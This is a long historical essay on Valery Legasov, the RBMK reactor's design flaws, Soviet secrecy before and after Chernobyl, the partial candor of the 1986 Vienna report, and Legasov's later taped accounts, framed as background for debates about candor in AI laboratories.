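# Valery Legasov's testimony on Chernobyl and its use in arguments about candor in AI labs

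## Legasov and the Soviet nuclear industry before the accident

Valery Legasov (1936–1988) was a Soviet chemist who helped lead the response to the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in April 1986. That August he presented the Soviet account of the accident to foreign experts in Vienna. He took his own life two years and a day after the explosion, leaving cassettes on which he had dictated a much harsher account of the industry he worked in. His name now comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence companies, over concerns that researchers may keep quiet about dangers they know of. Those who cite him see him as an insider who told the truth about a dangerous technology and suffered for it.

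How well he fits that role depends on which statements are meant, because people use "testimony" for three different things. The first is the Vienna report, the official account he delivered to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on 25–29 August 1986. The second is the tapes, his private recordings, which include an interview with the writer Ales Adamovich. The third is a fictional speech from a 2019 television drama, in which Legasov explains the reactor's flaws to a Soviet court.

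Legasov trained as a chemist in Moscow, spent about two years as an engineer at a nuclear plant in the Siberian city of Tomsk-7, and made his name with compounds of the noble gases, elements such as xenon that hardly react with anything. He joined the Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy in Moscow in 1962 and became its first deputy director in 1983. Reactor design was off limits to a chemist there, so he worked on related subjects, including the hazards of nuclear power compared with those of other energy sources. The institute was scientific adviser to the RBMK, the graphite-moderated, water-cooled reactor type used at Chernobyl, so his rank put him close to what its reactor physicists knew, though he lacked their training.

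### Who designed, ran and inspected the reactors

The RBMK was developed under the Ministry of Medium Machine Building (Sredmash), which secretively ran the Soviet nuclear weapons complex. The fullest account of how responsibility for the reactor was divided is in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, in which the agency's safety advisory group revised its first report on the accident. INSAG-7 also reprints the 1991 findings of a Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg, which worked for the safety regulator. A 1966 decree made Sredmash responsible for the reactor's design, scientific direction and fuel, and left the Ministry of Power to operate the plants. NIKIET, a Sredmash institute, was chief designer. The Kurchatov Institute was Scientific Manager, and Legasov sat on Sredmash's science and technology council. The state committee that supervised nuclear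 safety was a division of Sredmash until 1984, so the ministry was in effect still inspecting its own reactor when Chernobyl's Unit 4 started up.

Soviet rules required designers to list every departure from the safety regulations and to get the regulator's approval for each. The Shteynberg commission found many departures in the design of Unit 4 but no list of them. Because the departures were not recorded, nobody worked out measures to compensate for them, and the operating instructions described a safer reactor than the one the operators had.

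Secrecy made this worse. In *Chernobyl Notebook*, Grigory Medvedev (1989), a nuclear engineer who had worked at Chernobyl, recalled that ministries filtered news of accidents before it reached plant staff. Even after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which was known worldwide, he wrote that lower levels received only fragments that fitted the official line on safety. Senior party officials met the same secrecy. *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session* (Chernyaev, 1986) records one complaining of Sredmash's "super-secretiveness" at a July 1986 meeting. The secrecy continued after the accident. Shteynberg told Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, that NIKIET and the Kurchatov Institute refused to hand over data recorded by the reactor's instruments, although he was running an official inquiry.

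### How an RBMK works

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each split releases neutrons, which split more atoms. In an RBMK, the fuel sits in vertical tubes that run through a stack of graphite seven metres high and almost twelve across. The graphite slows the neutrons, which makes them much more likely to split uranium. Water flows up the tubes and boils, and the steam drives turbines. Operators control the chain reaction with rods that absorb neutrons, lowering them to reduce power and raising them to increase it. Reactivity is the tendency of the chain reaction to grow or die away, and it is positive when the reaction is growing and negative when it is dying away.

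The water also absorbs some neutrons. When it turns to steam it absorbs fewer, while the graphite goes on slowing them as before, so power rises and makes more steam, which raises power again. The void coefficient ("void" means a steam bubble) is the change in reactivity divided by the change in the share of steam in the coolant, and here it is positive. For an RBMK in its normal refuelling cycle, INSAG-7 gives 2.0 to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ per percentage point of steam, so turning all the water to steam would add 0.020 to 0.025 to the reactivity.

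The fraction of neutrons that emerge with a delay, β, is about 0.005 in these figures. These delayed neutrons keep a reactor slow enough to control. Once reactivity exceeds β, the chain reaction no longer depends on them, and power can multiply in a fraction of a second. A total loss of water would therefore add four to five times the reactivity needed for a runaway. The designers had calculated that reactivity would rise by only 2β and then turn negative, shutting the reactor down. Calculations in 1980, 1985 and 1987 gave a rise of 5β, and reactivity did not then turn negative.

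In other reactors, the last resort is to drop all the control rods at once. In the RBMK, this could briefly raise reactivity instead of lowering it. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging beneath the absorbing part to keep water out of the channel when the absorber was withdrawn. The graphite was shorter than the core, so when a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle with 1.25 metres of water above it and the same below. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed out the lower column of water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so reactivity at the bottom of the core rose before the absorber had travelled far enough to reduce it. This is called the rod effect, or positive scram effect. Full insertion took 18 seconds. A protection system has to act faster than the trouble grows, and Legasov later said in *Tape 5 Side A* (English translation, 2020) that this one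 was five to six times slower.

The danger of the rod effect depended on how many rods were already partly in the core. The operating rules expressed this as a margin, counted in equivalent rods. Below 26, the staff needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and at 15 they had to shut down. Operators believed the limit existed to keep power evenly spread across a very large core, but the margin also determined whether the emergency shutdown would work. Calculations after the accident showed that with a margin of about 30 rods, a shutdown cut reactivity strongly. With 15, it cut reactivity by less than one β in the first six seconds, and with 7 it added reactivity for the first eight seconds. The control room had no gauge for the margin. A computer about 50 metres from the console calculated it, which took 10 to 15 minutes.

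The RBMK also lacked full containment, a sealed structure around the reactor to hold radioactive material if everything else fails. The space around the core could withstand two burst tubes. If more burst, the pressure would lift the 2,000-tonne cover plate and tear the remaining tubes apart.

### The night of 26 April 1986

The accident happened during a test of backup power. Engineers wanted to know whether a turbine, spinning down after its steam supply stopped, could briefly power the cooling pumps. Staff began to lower the power of Unit 4 at 01:06 on 25 April, but at 14:00 the Kiev grid controller asked for a delay, and the reactor ran at about half power until 23:10. At 00:28 on 26 April, during a switch between control systems, power fell from about 500 megawatts to 30, out of a full thermal output of 3,200. Xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the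 core and holding the power down, so the operators pulled out more control rods. By about 01:00 they had steadied the reactor at 200 megawatts. The test plan called for 700, but they went ahead. A later calculation put the margin at that point at eight rods. At 01:23:04 they cut off the steam to the turbine. The pumps slowed, and for about half a minute the instruments showed nothing that called for action. At 01:23:40 the senior reactor control engineer pressed the emergency shutdown button, for a reason the Shteynberg commission could not establish. Three seconds later the alarms for excessive power came on. At 01:23:49 a signal indicated a burst fuel channel, and an operating log entry for 01:24 describes severe shocks and rods that had stopped before reaching the bottom.

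The advisory group thought the rod effect was probably decisive. NIKIET's calculations in 1990 reproduced the shift of power towards the bottom of the core, but the calculated shift was too small to damage the fuel, so its engineers looked for an additional trigger. The Shteynberg commission did not accept this. The dispute matters less for judging what the industry should have disclosed, because the fault was real and could have destroyed a reactor, and people in the industry had known of it for more than two years by the time of the accident.

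### What the designers knew

On 30 November 1975 an accident at Leningrad Unit 1, the first RBMK, destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactivity. The official cause was a manufacturing defect. A commission that Sredmash set up afterwards seems not to have believed this, since in May 1976 it asked for urgent work on the void effect and on a shutdown system fast enough to counter it. The Kurchatov Institute wanted an additional, faster system, but the plants got one only after Chernobyl. INSAG-7 confirms that the staff at Chernobyl did not know the nature and causes of the Leningrad accident. This is especially important because the Leningrad crew, like the one at Chernobyl, had been running with far fewer than 15 rods in the core.

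In 1982 fuel failed at Chernobyl's Unit 1. INSAG-7 lists this accident and the 1975 one at Leningrad as signs of major weaknesses in RBMK reactors, after which the industry made at most very limited changes. INSAG-7 gives much less information about the 1982 accident than about the 1975 one, and I would not base a charge of concealment on the 1982 accident. According to Chernyaev's notes, the energy minister, Anatoly Mayorets, told the Politburo that "we did not study" either accident. For 1975, that was true at most of his ministry. Sredmash had studied the accident, but the people who ran the reactors did not hear what it found.

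The rod effect appeared in November and December 1983, during start-up tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. According to the Shteynberg commission, the tests at Chernobyl's Unit 4, the reactor that later exploded, showed it as well, though accounts of the accident often mention only Ignalina. On 23 December 1983 the Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter that an emergency shutdown at reduced power might add reactivity, and that "a more thorough analysis will reveal other dangerous situations". It proposed redesigned rods and, until these were ready, a limit on how many rods operators could withdraw completely. In February 1984 NIKIET proposed a limit of 150 rods and told the plants that it was coming, but the limit never took effect. The commission calculated that it would have allowed a margin of only three to five rods.

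Secrecy explains the Leningrad case better than it explains the rod effect. In 1984 every RBMK plant received a limited warning about the rod effect. It described a coming restriction but did not explain that the shutdown system might fail without that restriction, and nobody followed it up. The advisory group attributed this to a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never arise. The Shteynberg commission likewise assumed that the designers knew of the faults but had not worked out that they could lead to disaster. On this account, the failure was less sinister than deliberate concealment, but it left the operators just as ignorant.

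### Legasov's public assurances

Legasov hinted at none of this in his public statements from these years. At the Politburo meeting of July 1986, according to notes by his aide Chernyaev, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev recalled a *Pravda* article for the thirtieth anniversary of the first Soviet nuclear power plant, according to which the industry could serve as "a benchmark of safety". "Academician Legasov signed it," he added. The plant opened on 27 June 1954, according to an IAEA account of the Soviet programme, so the article must have appeared around June 1984, half a year after the Kurchatov Institute's letter. The wording rests on Gorbachev's memory and Chernyaev's notes, but it fits the style of the time. Medvedev records that on 25 June 1984 *Pravda* carried a piece by another institute director, who called nuclear stations "convenient and reliable to operate".

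In January 1986 Legasov put his name to another such piece, in *Soviet Life*, an English-language magazine that the Soviet embassy published in Washington. (The next month's issue carried Rylskii (1986), *Peace and Plenty in Pripyat*, about the pleasant town beside the Chernobyl plant.) Legasov and his co-authors claimed that no nuclear accident had seriously threatened personnel or risked contamination. This was false. The Leningrad accident had released radioactivity. According to Medvedev, half the fuel assemblies in one reactor at the Beloyarsk plant in the Urals had melted in 1977, and the staff who repaired it were exposed to heavy radiation. Soviet plants also made 1,042 emergency shutdowns between 1981 and 1985, 381 of them at RBMK reactors, according to the Government Commission's report in Savranskaya (2020), *Top Secret Chernobyl*. An emergency shutdown is a safety measure, not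 an accident, but the number of them does not suggest that the plants were a model of safety.

Whether Legasov knew he was misleading his readers is harder to settle. The letter of December 1983 came from his own institute in the year he became its first deputy director, so he probably could have known of the rod effect, but this does not prove that he did. On the tapes he later claimed to have doubted the RBMK's safety systems before the accident, but if he did, he did not publish those doubts. Anatoly Alexandrov, his superior at the institute, was similarly inconsistent about nuclear risk. About a year before Chernobyl he told a meeting of party members in the power ministry that God was still sparing them, since "we have not yet had a Pennsylvania". In 1974 he had dismissed fears of radioactive pollution by asking his fellow academicians what a nuclear war would do.

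The first official report to reach the Politburo on 26 April stated that the fire was out by 3:30, the core was cooling, and no one needed to be evacuated, according to documents in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019). The leadership nevertheless formed a Government Commission that morning under Boris Shcherbina, a deputy prime minister, to manage the accident and investigate its causes. Legasov first heard of the explosion at about ten o'clock at a routine party meeting, where the speaker said that "they have somehow messed things up there" but that it would not stop nuclear energy. Around midday he learned that he was on the commission, as he recalled in the memoir excerpted in Nuclear Engineering International's *Legasov suicide leaves unanswered questions*. He flew out with Shcherbina the same day. In Pripyat he took charge of containing the radiation, which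 meant finding a way to put out a burning reactor whose condition nobody yet understood.

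## What the Soviet leadership knew and what Vienna was told in 1986

On 3 July 1986 Shcherbina presented the Government Commission's findings to the Politburo, the ruling committee of the Communist Party. Two records of the meeting are available in English: the official working notes, *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (CC CPSU Politburo, 1986), and Chernyaev's shorter notes. They show what the leadership knew less than eight weeks before Soviet experts explained the accident to the world.

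### The Politburo meeting of 3 July

Shcherbina named two causes, violations by the plant's staff and serious flaws in the reactor's design. He said the two were "not equivalent" and put the staff's mistakes first. The staff had switched off the emergency cooling system, blocked an automatic shutdown, and let the margin of control rods fall to 13 on the morning of 25 April and to between six and eight during the test. He said they had broken the rules under more or less normal conditions, not in the confusion of a sudden emergency.

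Shcherbina was almost as critical of the reactor. He said experience had shown that its positive void coefficient was twice as high as the designers had projected. He also said the control rods could increase the void effect as they began to enter the core, which is a slightly garbled description of the rod effect. Staff negligence accounted for only 35 of Chernobyl's 104 emergency shutdowns in five years. Experts working for the Commission had found the RBMK "incompatible with modern safety requirements" and expected that an international inspection would leave it "ostracized". Shcherbina recommended finishing six units already under construction and then building no more plants of this type.

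The men responsible for the reactor did not accept this. Alexander Meshkov, the first deputy minister of Sredmash, insisted that the RBMK was safe if operators followed the rules. His minister, Efim Slavsky, called the accident a "hand-made explosion". Gorbachev told Meshkov that he was defending his professional pride.

Viktor Bryukhanov, who had been director of the Chernobyl plant since 1970, told the Politburo that his staff had been confident their emergency button was very reliable. He said he had not known why there was a limit of 15 rods, or about the 1975 accident at Leningrad, which he thought was similar to the 1982 accident at his own plant. Gennady Shasharin, the deputy energy minister in charge of nuclear stations, said that neither the staff nor his ministry had known the reactor could accelerate in this way. When asked whether he had known before the accident that the reactor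 was unreliable, he replied, "Yes, but you will not find it in the papers."

Legasov spoke more frankly here than he had in his articles. He said the RBMK fell short of international and Soviet requirements on several levels and had no external hood, meaning containment. He said it was "our fault" that the scientists had not kept watch over it, and "I am personally to blame for this as well." He also said that its weak spot "has been known for 15 years", though the notes do not record which weak spot he meant. That would date the knowledge to 1971, about two years before the first RBMK started up, so by his account the industry had built the whole series knowing about the problem.

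Legasov also qualified his confession. He told the Politburo that one could not call the RBMK a bad machine, since its designers had worked to the requirements of 25 years earlier, and that foreign scientists had ranked the Leningrad station third in the world for performance. Shcherbina reminded the meeting that a Kurchatov Institute publication had declared the safety problem solved, and that Legasov had taken part in the study.

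By the end of the meeting Gorbachev had decided that the personnel were to blame for the accident and the reactor's design for its scale. Shasharin had said the same. This position was convenient because it let the leadership admit the design flaws while still blaming the operators for causing the disaster.

### The argument over what to tell other countries

Mayorets, the energy minister, said foreign publications showed that Western specialists had already modelled the accident. He asked what the Soviet side should do at the coming IAEA meeting: "present lies to the IAEA?" Gorbachev agreed, and wanted the resolution to commit the government to informing the IAEA and the world honestly. He argued that secrecy would hurt the Soviet Union because the West knew the facts anyway, but he made an exception for anything specifically military. In the same closing speech, he told his colleagues not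 to rush to publish information about their own meeting.

The Soviet leadership had a practical reason to be open, especially about what foreigners could check. Foreigners could measure fallout and calculate how a graphite reactor would behave, but they couldn't look up the records of the 1983 tests at Ignalina or the minutes of a closed inquiry.

The disputes in Moscow also affected who supplied the evidence. Ivan Yemelyanov, a senior designer at NIKIET, had tried to persuade the Commission that a failed pump or a broken pipe had caused the accident, but investigators found all the pumps in place. Shcherbina held NIKIET and the Kurchatov Institute partly responsible. Both institutes then provided material for the Vienna report, *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy, 1986). The report, which had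 23 authors including Legasov, drew on the Commission's conclusions but did not repeat the Commission's criticism of either institute.

### Legasov in Vienna

The main part of the report ran to 56 pages in the IAEA's translation, and there were seven technical annexes. Some foreign specialists could read it before they arrived. The US Department of Energy's translation, *The Accident at the Chernobyl AES and Its Consequences* (State Committee for Using the Atomic Energy of USSR, 1986), is dated 17 August, eight days before the meeting opened. According to Physics Today's *Soviets Assess Cause of Chernobyl Accident* (1986), Legasov led a delegation of 28 specialists. The UKAEA, Britain's atomic energy authority, put total attendance at about 400 experts.

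John Gittus, who attended for the UKAEA, described the opening on 25 August in his notes, *IAEA Post Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (Gittus, 1986). Legasov called the accident a disaster, said that his country would be open to suggestions about limiting its effects, and defended nuclear power as essential to the next stage of Soviet development. In the afternoon he turned to the causes, keeping close to the written report but adding some points of his own. He said the operators had felt under extreme pressure to finish the test that night because their next chance was a year away. He also said the designers had made "a tremendous psychological mistake" in failing to foresee that operators might both switch off protection systems and ignore the rule on control rods. With hindsight, he said, engineers could have prevented the accident very easily by technical means.

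This went further than the written report, which stated only that the designers had thought such a combination of events impossible. But the fault Legasov conceded was that the designers had trusted the operators too much. He compared the test to an airline pilot opening the doors and switching off safety systems in flight. Unlike a pilot, who knows what an open door does to an aircraft, the operators at Chernobyl did not know what their shutdown button could do. The word "hindsight" is also hard to reconcile with his having told the Politburo that the weak spot was 15 years old.

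The Soviet presentations impressed the audience. A British telegram from the meeting, listed in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Chernobyl* (2017), praised "serious and well-prepared presentations by the Soviet experts". Physics Today called the report "very frank" but noted that it put heavy blame on the reactor staff. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Despite revealing Chernobyl hearings, nagging questions remain*, Legasov said he was pleased by the atmosphere of "solidarity, rather than criticism". At the closing session, according to *29 August, Plenary Session*, the chairmen of the working groups believed they understood the accident in broad outline, and left matters such as the break-up of the fuel and the burning of the graphite for later discussion.

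### Three accounts compared

The table compares what the Politburo heard, what the Soviet experts reported in Vienna, and what the IAEA's advisory group concluded six years later.

| Matter | Politburo, July 1986 | Vienna, August 1986 | INSAG-7, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Void coefficient | Positive, and twice the design value | Positive, with a figure; the design had allowed for it | Positive in normal operation, although the design documents gave it as negative |
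| Rod effect | Rods could increase the void effect as they began to enter the core | No direct statement; a sentence about a planned modification implies it | Probably decisive; known since 1983 and never corrected |
| Earlier accidents | Leningrad in 1975 and Chernobyl in 1982 | None named in the main report or in the annex on RBMK operating experience | Both had exposed major weaknesses |
| Operator violations | The main cause, aggravated by design flaws | The "prime cause"; a list of six | Several broke no rule; the low rod margin did |
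| Helicopter drops | No discussion in the translated notes | Among decisions judged "basically correct" | No reassessment |

The Soviet delegation disclosed that the RBMK had a positive void coefficient, but not that it was larger than the designers had expected. The Vienna report listed the coefficient among the reactor's shortcomings, gave its size, and explained that it had made the power surge much worse. But it said the design provided protection that took this property into account. Later accounts disagree about what the designers had expected. Shcherbina's "twice" implies a smaller positive value, whereas INSAG-7 says the design documentation gave a negative one.

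The rod effect is the most serious omission, but the delegation did not withhold it completely. In a chapter on improvements, the Vienna report explains that all rods would in future stay at least 1.2 metres inside the core. This would prevent reactivity from continuing to rise in the lower part of the core "as the rods move down from the upper stops". A specialist who read that sentence closely could have worked out the problem. The State Committee's second annex also mentions graphite in the rods' displacers, in a passage about radiation shielding. However, the chapter on causes never says that pressing the emergency button could raise the power. It describes how reactivity grew in the seconds after the operator pressed the button, and attributes the failure of the shutdown to the staff's violations.

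The earlier accidents at Leningrad and at Chernobyl's own Unit 1 are a plainer case of omission. The annex on operating experience would have been the natural place to describe them. Instead, it states that a series of improvements had "ensured reliable and safe operation" and reports successful tests of running some units at up to 107 per cent of rated power. The Politburo had heard about both accidents only weeks before.

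### The rules the operators were supposed to have broken

Two of the charges against the operators look weaker beside the Politburo notes. On one of them, the Vienna report's chapter on causes said that the regulations forbade a margin of fewer than 30 rods, and Legasov repeated the figure in his talk. Shcherbina had given the Politburo the actual minimum, 15, and had listed a minimum of 30 among the new measures for making the reactors safer. The Vienna report is also inconsistent. An earlier chapter described the six to eight rods left at the end as no more than half the permitted minimum, which fits a limit of about 15, not 30. Thirty rods was also the normal working margin, so this may have been confusion rather than deceit. The operators had broken the rule on either figure, but the higher one made their violation look twice as large.

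The second charge concerns operation at low power. During the week after the meeting, Soviet experts told the IAEA's advisory group that the rules forbade continuous operation below 700 megawatts. The group repeated this in its first report, but INSAG-7 later acknowledged that no design document, regulation or operating instruction had contained such a ban. Shcherbina had told the Politburo that the rule was established "now", after the accident. INSAG-7 does not identify the experts, so there is no basis for attributing the statement to Legasov personally.

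Of the six violations on the Vienna list, the review largely upheld only the low rod margin. The chief engineer had authorised disconnecting the emergency cooling system, as the rules allowed, although the staff then left it disconnected for about 11 hours. Blocking the turbine signal was normal procedure at low power. No document forbade running all eight coolant pumps, but some of them exceeded the permitted flow. The operators failed to reset one water-level protection, but another remained in force throughout.

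### The success of the helicopter drops

Between 27 April and 10 May, helicopter crews dropped about 5,000 tonnes of boron, dolomite, sand, clay and lead onto the reactor. The Soviet report to Vienna said this covered the core in a layer that absorbed radioactive particles, and called the decisions taken to contain the accident "basically correct". Its own figures make the success less clear. It estimated that the daily release fell from 12 million curies (a unit of radioactivity) on 26 April to 2 million by 30 April, then rose to 8 million on 5 May before dropping to 0.1 million the next day. The stated uncertainty of plus or minus 50 per cent is too small to explain the fourfold rise.

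The Soviet report attributed the rise in the radioactive release to heat that the fuel was still producing. INSAG's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1, concluded that the material dropped on the reactor had insulated the core, which heated up again. It still judged that the response as a whole had probably reduced the release in the first days. The Soviet delegation gave a favourable verdict on the response but also published the numbers that allowed others to question it. INSAG-7 dealt with the causes of the accident and did not revisit this question.

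### How INSAG-1 took over the Soviet account

The advisory group wrote INSAG-1 in a week, from 30 August to 5 September, with help from Soviet experts. INSAG-1 described the Soviet presentation as "frank and open" and took its main body from it. The group warned that it would be surprising if every detail proved correct, but still repeated the 30-rod minimum and the claim that the operators had "deliberately and in violation of rules" withdrawn most of the rods.

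They also introduced the term "safety culture", meaning the attitudes and practices that should make safety come first at a nuclear plant, and made its absence at Chernobyl one of their main criticisms. At first they applied the term mostly to the people in the control room, because the Soviet evidence was about them, though it could also have covered designers and ministries. In a separate report in 1991, the group traced safety culture back to national law and the conduct of managers. INSAG-7 later found it missing throughout the Soviet system, in design and regulation as much as in operation.

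The revision began when analysts tried to reproduce the surge using the data from Vienna on rod positions and power distribution. Power had been concentrated near the top and bottom of the core, which seemed to imply a weaker void effect than the Soviet model needed. Some analysts could not match the published course of the accident, so they looked for another mechanism and found the rod effect. It apparently first became public in Western analyses, and Soviet experts acknowledged it at a conference in Vienna in 1987, a year after Legasov's presentation. Much of the remaining evidence came from Shteynberg's inquiry and from a second one under Armen Abagyan, who had helped write the Vienna report.

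The group wrote in 1992 that its first report would have been different if the Soviet side had revealed the features of the control rods. It called it "reprehensible" that the industry had known of the fault for so long without removing it. The group shifted its emphasis to the reactor's design and to the failure to share experience between plants, and between designers and operators. It still criticized the staff, who had "reprehensibly" changed the test plan on the spot when the reactor was plainly not in the intended condition. A critic later objected in Nuclear Engineering International that the group had kept an error about the temperature of the cooling water, which the critic had pointed out to the IAEA in 1987.

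### Whether partial candor was worth it

Legasov's defenders can argue that he obtained as much openness as the Soviet system would allow, and that this openness led to safer reactors and better international cooperation. The timing weakens the second claim, because both efforts began before the Vienna meeting. Shcherbina had already presented the main changes to the RBMK on 3 July. Work on international agreements about notification and assistance after nuclear accidents was also under way, and Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, announced on the meeting's first morning that states would adopt them in September. The meeting may still have helped both efforts along.

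A better argument for partial candor is that the delegation gave foreign analysts real data, which the analysts used to find the fault the delegation had not explained. A vaguer report, or none, would have made this much harder.

The treatment of the operators counts against this reading. The Vienna report said that the staff had "lost any feeling for the hazards involved" and were not familiar enough with the reactor's special features. It did not add that the designers had failed to explain the most dangerous of those features to the staff. Bryukhanov's answers on 3 July had made the ignorance at the plant plain to everyone in the room, including Legasov. The trust that the delegation won prolonged the injustice. The advisory group's members found the Soviet explanation plausible and, as they admitted in INSAG-7, did not try to construct alternatives. They took six years to formally correct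 the record. On the question of blame, I find the critical reading the stronger of the two, even though the operators had made serious mistakes of their own.

Legasov is often quoted as saying afterwards that he did not lie in Vienna but did not tell the full truth. The wording is best treated as attributed to him, not as established. He would have said it after the meeting, so it cannot come from the July notes or the report itself, and INSAG-7 does not quote it in its main text, where such an admission would have been highly relevant. The Politburo notes confirm that he did not tell the full truth, whether or not he later said so. The claim not to have lied is more generous than the evidence allows if applied to the whole delegation, given what its experts told the advisory group about the 700-megawatt rule.

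## What Legasov said on the tapes, 1987–1988

Legasov went further in private than he had in Vienna. He filled five cassettes with a memoir of the accident and his years in the industry, notes for an article that *Scientific American* had requested, and a conversation with the Belarusian writer Ales Adamovich. The memoir is long and fairly guarded. In the notes, he told three colleagues what to write for foreign readers. He spoke most bluntly in the conversation with Adamovich.

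### Dating and reading the recordings

The memoir cannot be earlier than the summer of 1987, because in *Tape 4 Side A* Legasov mentions robots that his institute finished that summer. In the notes, which come next on the same cassette, he refers in *Tape 4 Side B* to "the latest accident in Brazil", evidently the one at Goiânia in September 1987, when scrap collectors broke open an abandoned radiotherapy source. In the interview that follows, he speaks of the Chernobyl managers as already convicted, and their trial ended in July 1987. If he recorded in the order in which the cassette plays, he spoke to Adamovich in the autumn of 1987 at the earliest. Nothing in these passages places them in the last days of his life, when the 2019 drama has him recording.

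Most English quotations come from a volunteer translation. Santa Clara University's catalogue entry, *The Legasov Tapes*, lists Yury Timofeyev as the translation's publisher. A Russian transcript, Legasov's *About the accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant*, includes notes in which investigators from the Russian Prosecutor General's Office confirm that the text matches the audio. The audio has gaps, including two where Legasov was explaining how the first Soviet power station got its protection system, apparently from military reactors. Another gap comes as he starts to give an example of what could be done to prevent the next accident. It is unknown who erased these passages or why. At least one break was deliberate, as one of the two men switched off a recorder when Adamovich asked what Gorbachev had said on the telephone.

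Legasov was speaking from memory, so his figures need checking. In the memoir, he describes about 2,500 tonnes of graphite burning at a tonne an hour for 240 hours. In the notes, he repeats the calculation with 2,400 tonnes and correctly gets 2,400 hours.

*Pravda* printed extracts from the memoir on 20 May 1988, about three weeks after his death. In them, according to Nuclear Engineering International, he blamed the designers for being slow to correct a protection system whose faults they recognised. He also described a transcript, kept in his safe, in which one operator told another to carry out steps that someone had crossed out in their instructions. He called the accident the "apotheosis" of decades of bad economic management. These were serious charges for the party's own newspaper to print, but the magazine's summary of the extracts does not include what he told Adamovich about bonuses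 and careers.

### The argument for containment

Legasov's main argument, which he made both in the notes and to Adamovich, was that any dangerous plant needs three safeguards. The device must be as reliable as possible. The owner must make its operation equally reliable, with trained staff, good discipline and equipment that is easy to run. Neither can be 100 per cent reliable, because parts fail and people do the wrong thing, by mistake or on purpose. The designer must therefore assume that an accident will happen and enclose the device in a strong dome or an underground chamber to contain the damage.

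The Soviet industry relied on the first two measures, and its experience seemed to justify this. Its early reactors belonged to the weapons complex, where crews were highly trained and military inspectors checked every piece of equipment. Legasov objected that civilian power stations had neither, and that there were many more of them. By his count, the Soviet Union had 28 power reactors without containment. Half were RBMKs and half were VVERs, which keep their fuel and water inside a single large steel vessel. If each reactor had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a major accident in a year, a figure chosen purely for illustration, four reactors would have one every 250 years on average, and 28 would have one about every 36 years.

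He traced the missing containments to a planning error. The Soviet Union built the world's first nuclear power station and two more, then almost stopped, because Gosplan, the state planning committee, believed coal, gas and oil would be enough. By the early 1960s it was clear they would not be. About 80 per cent of the population and industry was in the European part of the country, where Donets basin coal was running short and fuel from elsewhere was expensive to transport. The industry had lost ten years and had to build quickly on a fixed budget.

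Containment added 25 to 30 per cent to the cost of a station, so the same money would have built 20 to 23 per cent fewer stations (Legasov said 20 to 30 per cent). The planners chose to build more stations without containment. There were also too few factories able to make the steel vessels for VVERs, and each vessel took two or three years. Efim Slavsky, the head of Sredmash, then offered a design that became the RBMK, which was based on his ministry's military reactors and needed no such vessel.

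Legasov concluded that if containment had been compulsory, nobody could have built an RBMK, because it was too large to fit inside a containment structure. That would have been true unless the planners had found a way to exempt the reactor. His argument is stronger than the claim that a dome would have contained the accident, because a dome might have failed. He told Adamovich that the Americans had suffered a worse accident at Three Mile Island and kept everything inside, but that accident did not involve an explosion like the one at Chernobyl.

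Legasov also placed the decisive mistake in the 1960s, long before he had any authority. He called the energy leaders of that period "the main criminals" and named Slavsky among them. He blamed the operators too. He told Adamovich that the courts had convicted them "absolutely legally", and in the notes he called their mistakes monstrous, though INSAG-7 later cleared them of several of the violations on the Vienna list.

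### Three mistakes in the design

Legasov said the RBMK also had at least three major design errors. One was its single emergency protection system. Good practice required two, working on different physical principles, and one of them had to act without the operator. The designers replied that the reactor had 211 control rods and therefore 211 systems. Legasov called this rubbish, since all the rods would stay where they were if the operator fell ill or died. This overstated his case, because sensors could also trigger the rods, as he acknowledged in the memoir. But the designers' answer did not address the fact that 211 copies of one mechanism can all fail for the same reason.

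The fourth cassette ran out as Legasov was about to name the second error. The fifth begins with him comparing the speed of the reaction with the speed of the control rods, so the error was presumably that the protection was too slow. He said that reactivity grew 13-fold every second, while a rod took five or six seconds to descend. He probably meant power, which at that rate would multiply more than 2,000 times in three seconds. He concluded that the protection was five to six times too slow, apparently by comparing the rod's five or six seconds with one second. INSAG-7 gives the descent time as 18 seconds, so by his own method he understated the problem about threefold. He may have meant the time a rod needed before it had any useful effect, but he would still have understated the problem, since six seconds was not enough when the rod margin was low.

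The third error was that station staff could switch off the protection too easily. Missile systems required two or three people to turn keys together, and Legasov found it strange that a reactor did not.

The rod effect is missing from this list. In the notes for *Scientific American*, Legasov said specialists still disagreed about how the reactivity had been added, and that the details were "not so important" because several routes were possible. Other Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. He came closer to it in the memoir, where he said that the protection system was defective, that a number of scientists had known this and suggested a remedy, and that the designer had been in no hurry. He did not say there that the emergency button could raise the power.

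Legasov was more exact about the void coefficient, which he said had been much higher than one β and higher than the physicists had calculated. INSAG-7 agrees. He also called its size "unexpected". That may be true of the original calculations, but a Sredmash commission had brought up the void effect in 1976.

### Why the specialists kept quiet

Legasov's explanation of the silence centres on Viktor Sidorenko, who ran the nuclear reactors department at the Kurchatov Institute. Sidorenko had argued in a doctoral thesis, and then in a book, that no nuclear station of any type should operate without containment. By Legasov's account, Sidorenko's own subordinates turned against him. The institute belonged to the ministry Sredmash, which paid the bonuses. A department head could do without an extra 100 roubles a month, but a researcher on 180 could not, because the bonus made up more than a third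 of his total pay. Anyone who "squealed" about containment would lose the bonus, and anyone who said something wrong would not get published or get a dissertation through. Legasov first said that they had expelled Sidorenko, then corrected himself and said they had made his working life intolerable. Sidorenko left for the new state safety regulator, which he had helped to create.

Bonuses also rewarded speed. Legasov said that welders at the Kola plant in the far north had laid an electrode in a joint of the main coolant pipe and run a light weld over the top. A welder and an inspector had both signed the paperwork for a seam that did not exist. The plant found out only because an operator noticed something odd.

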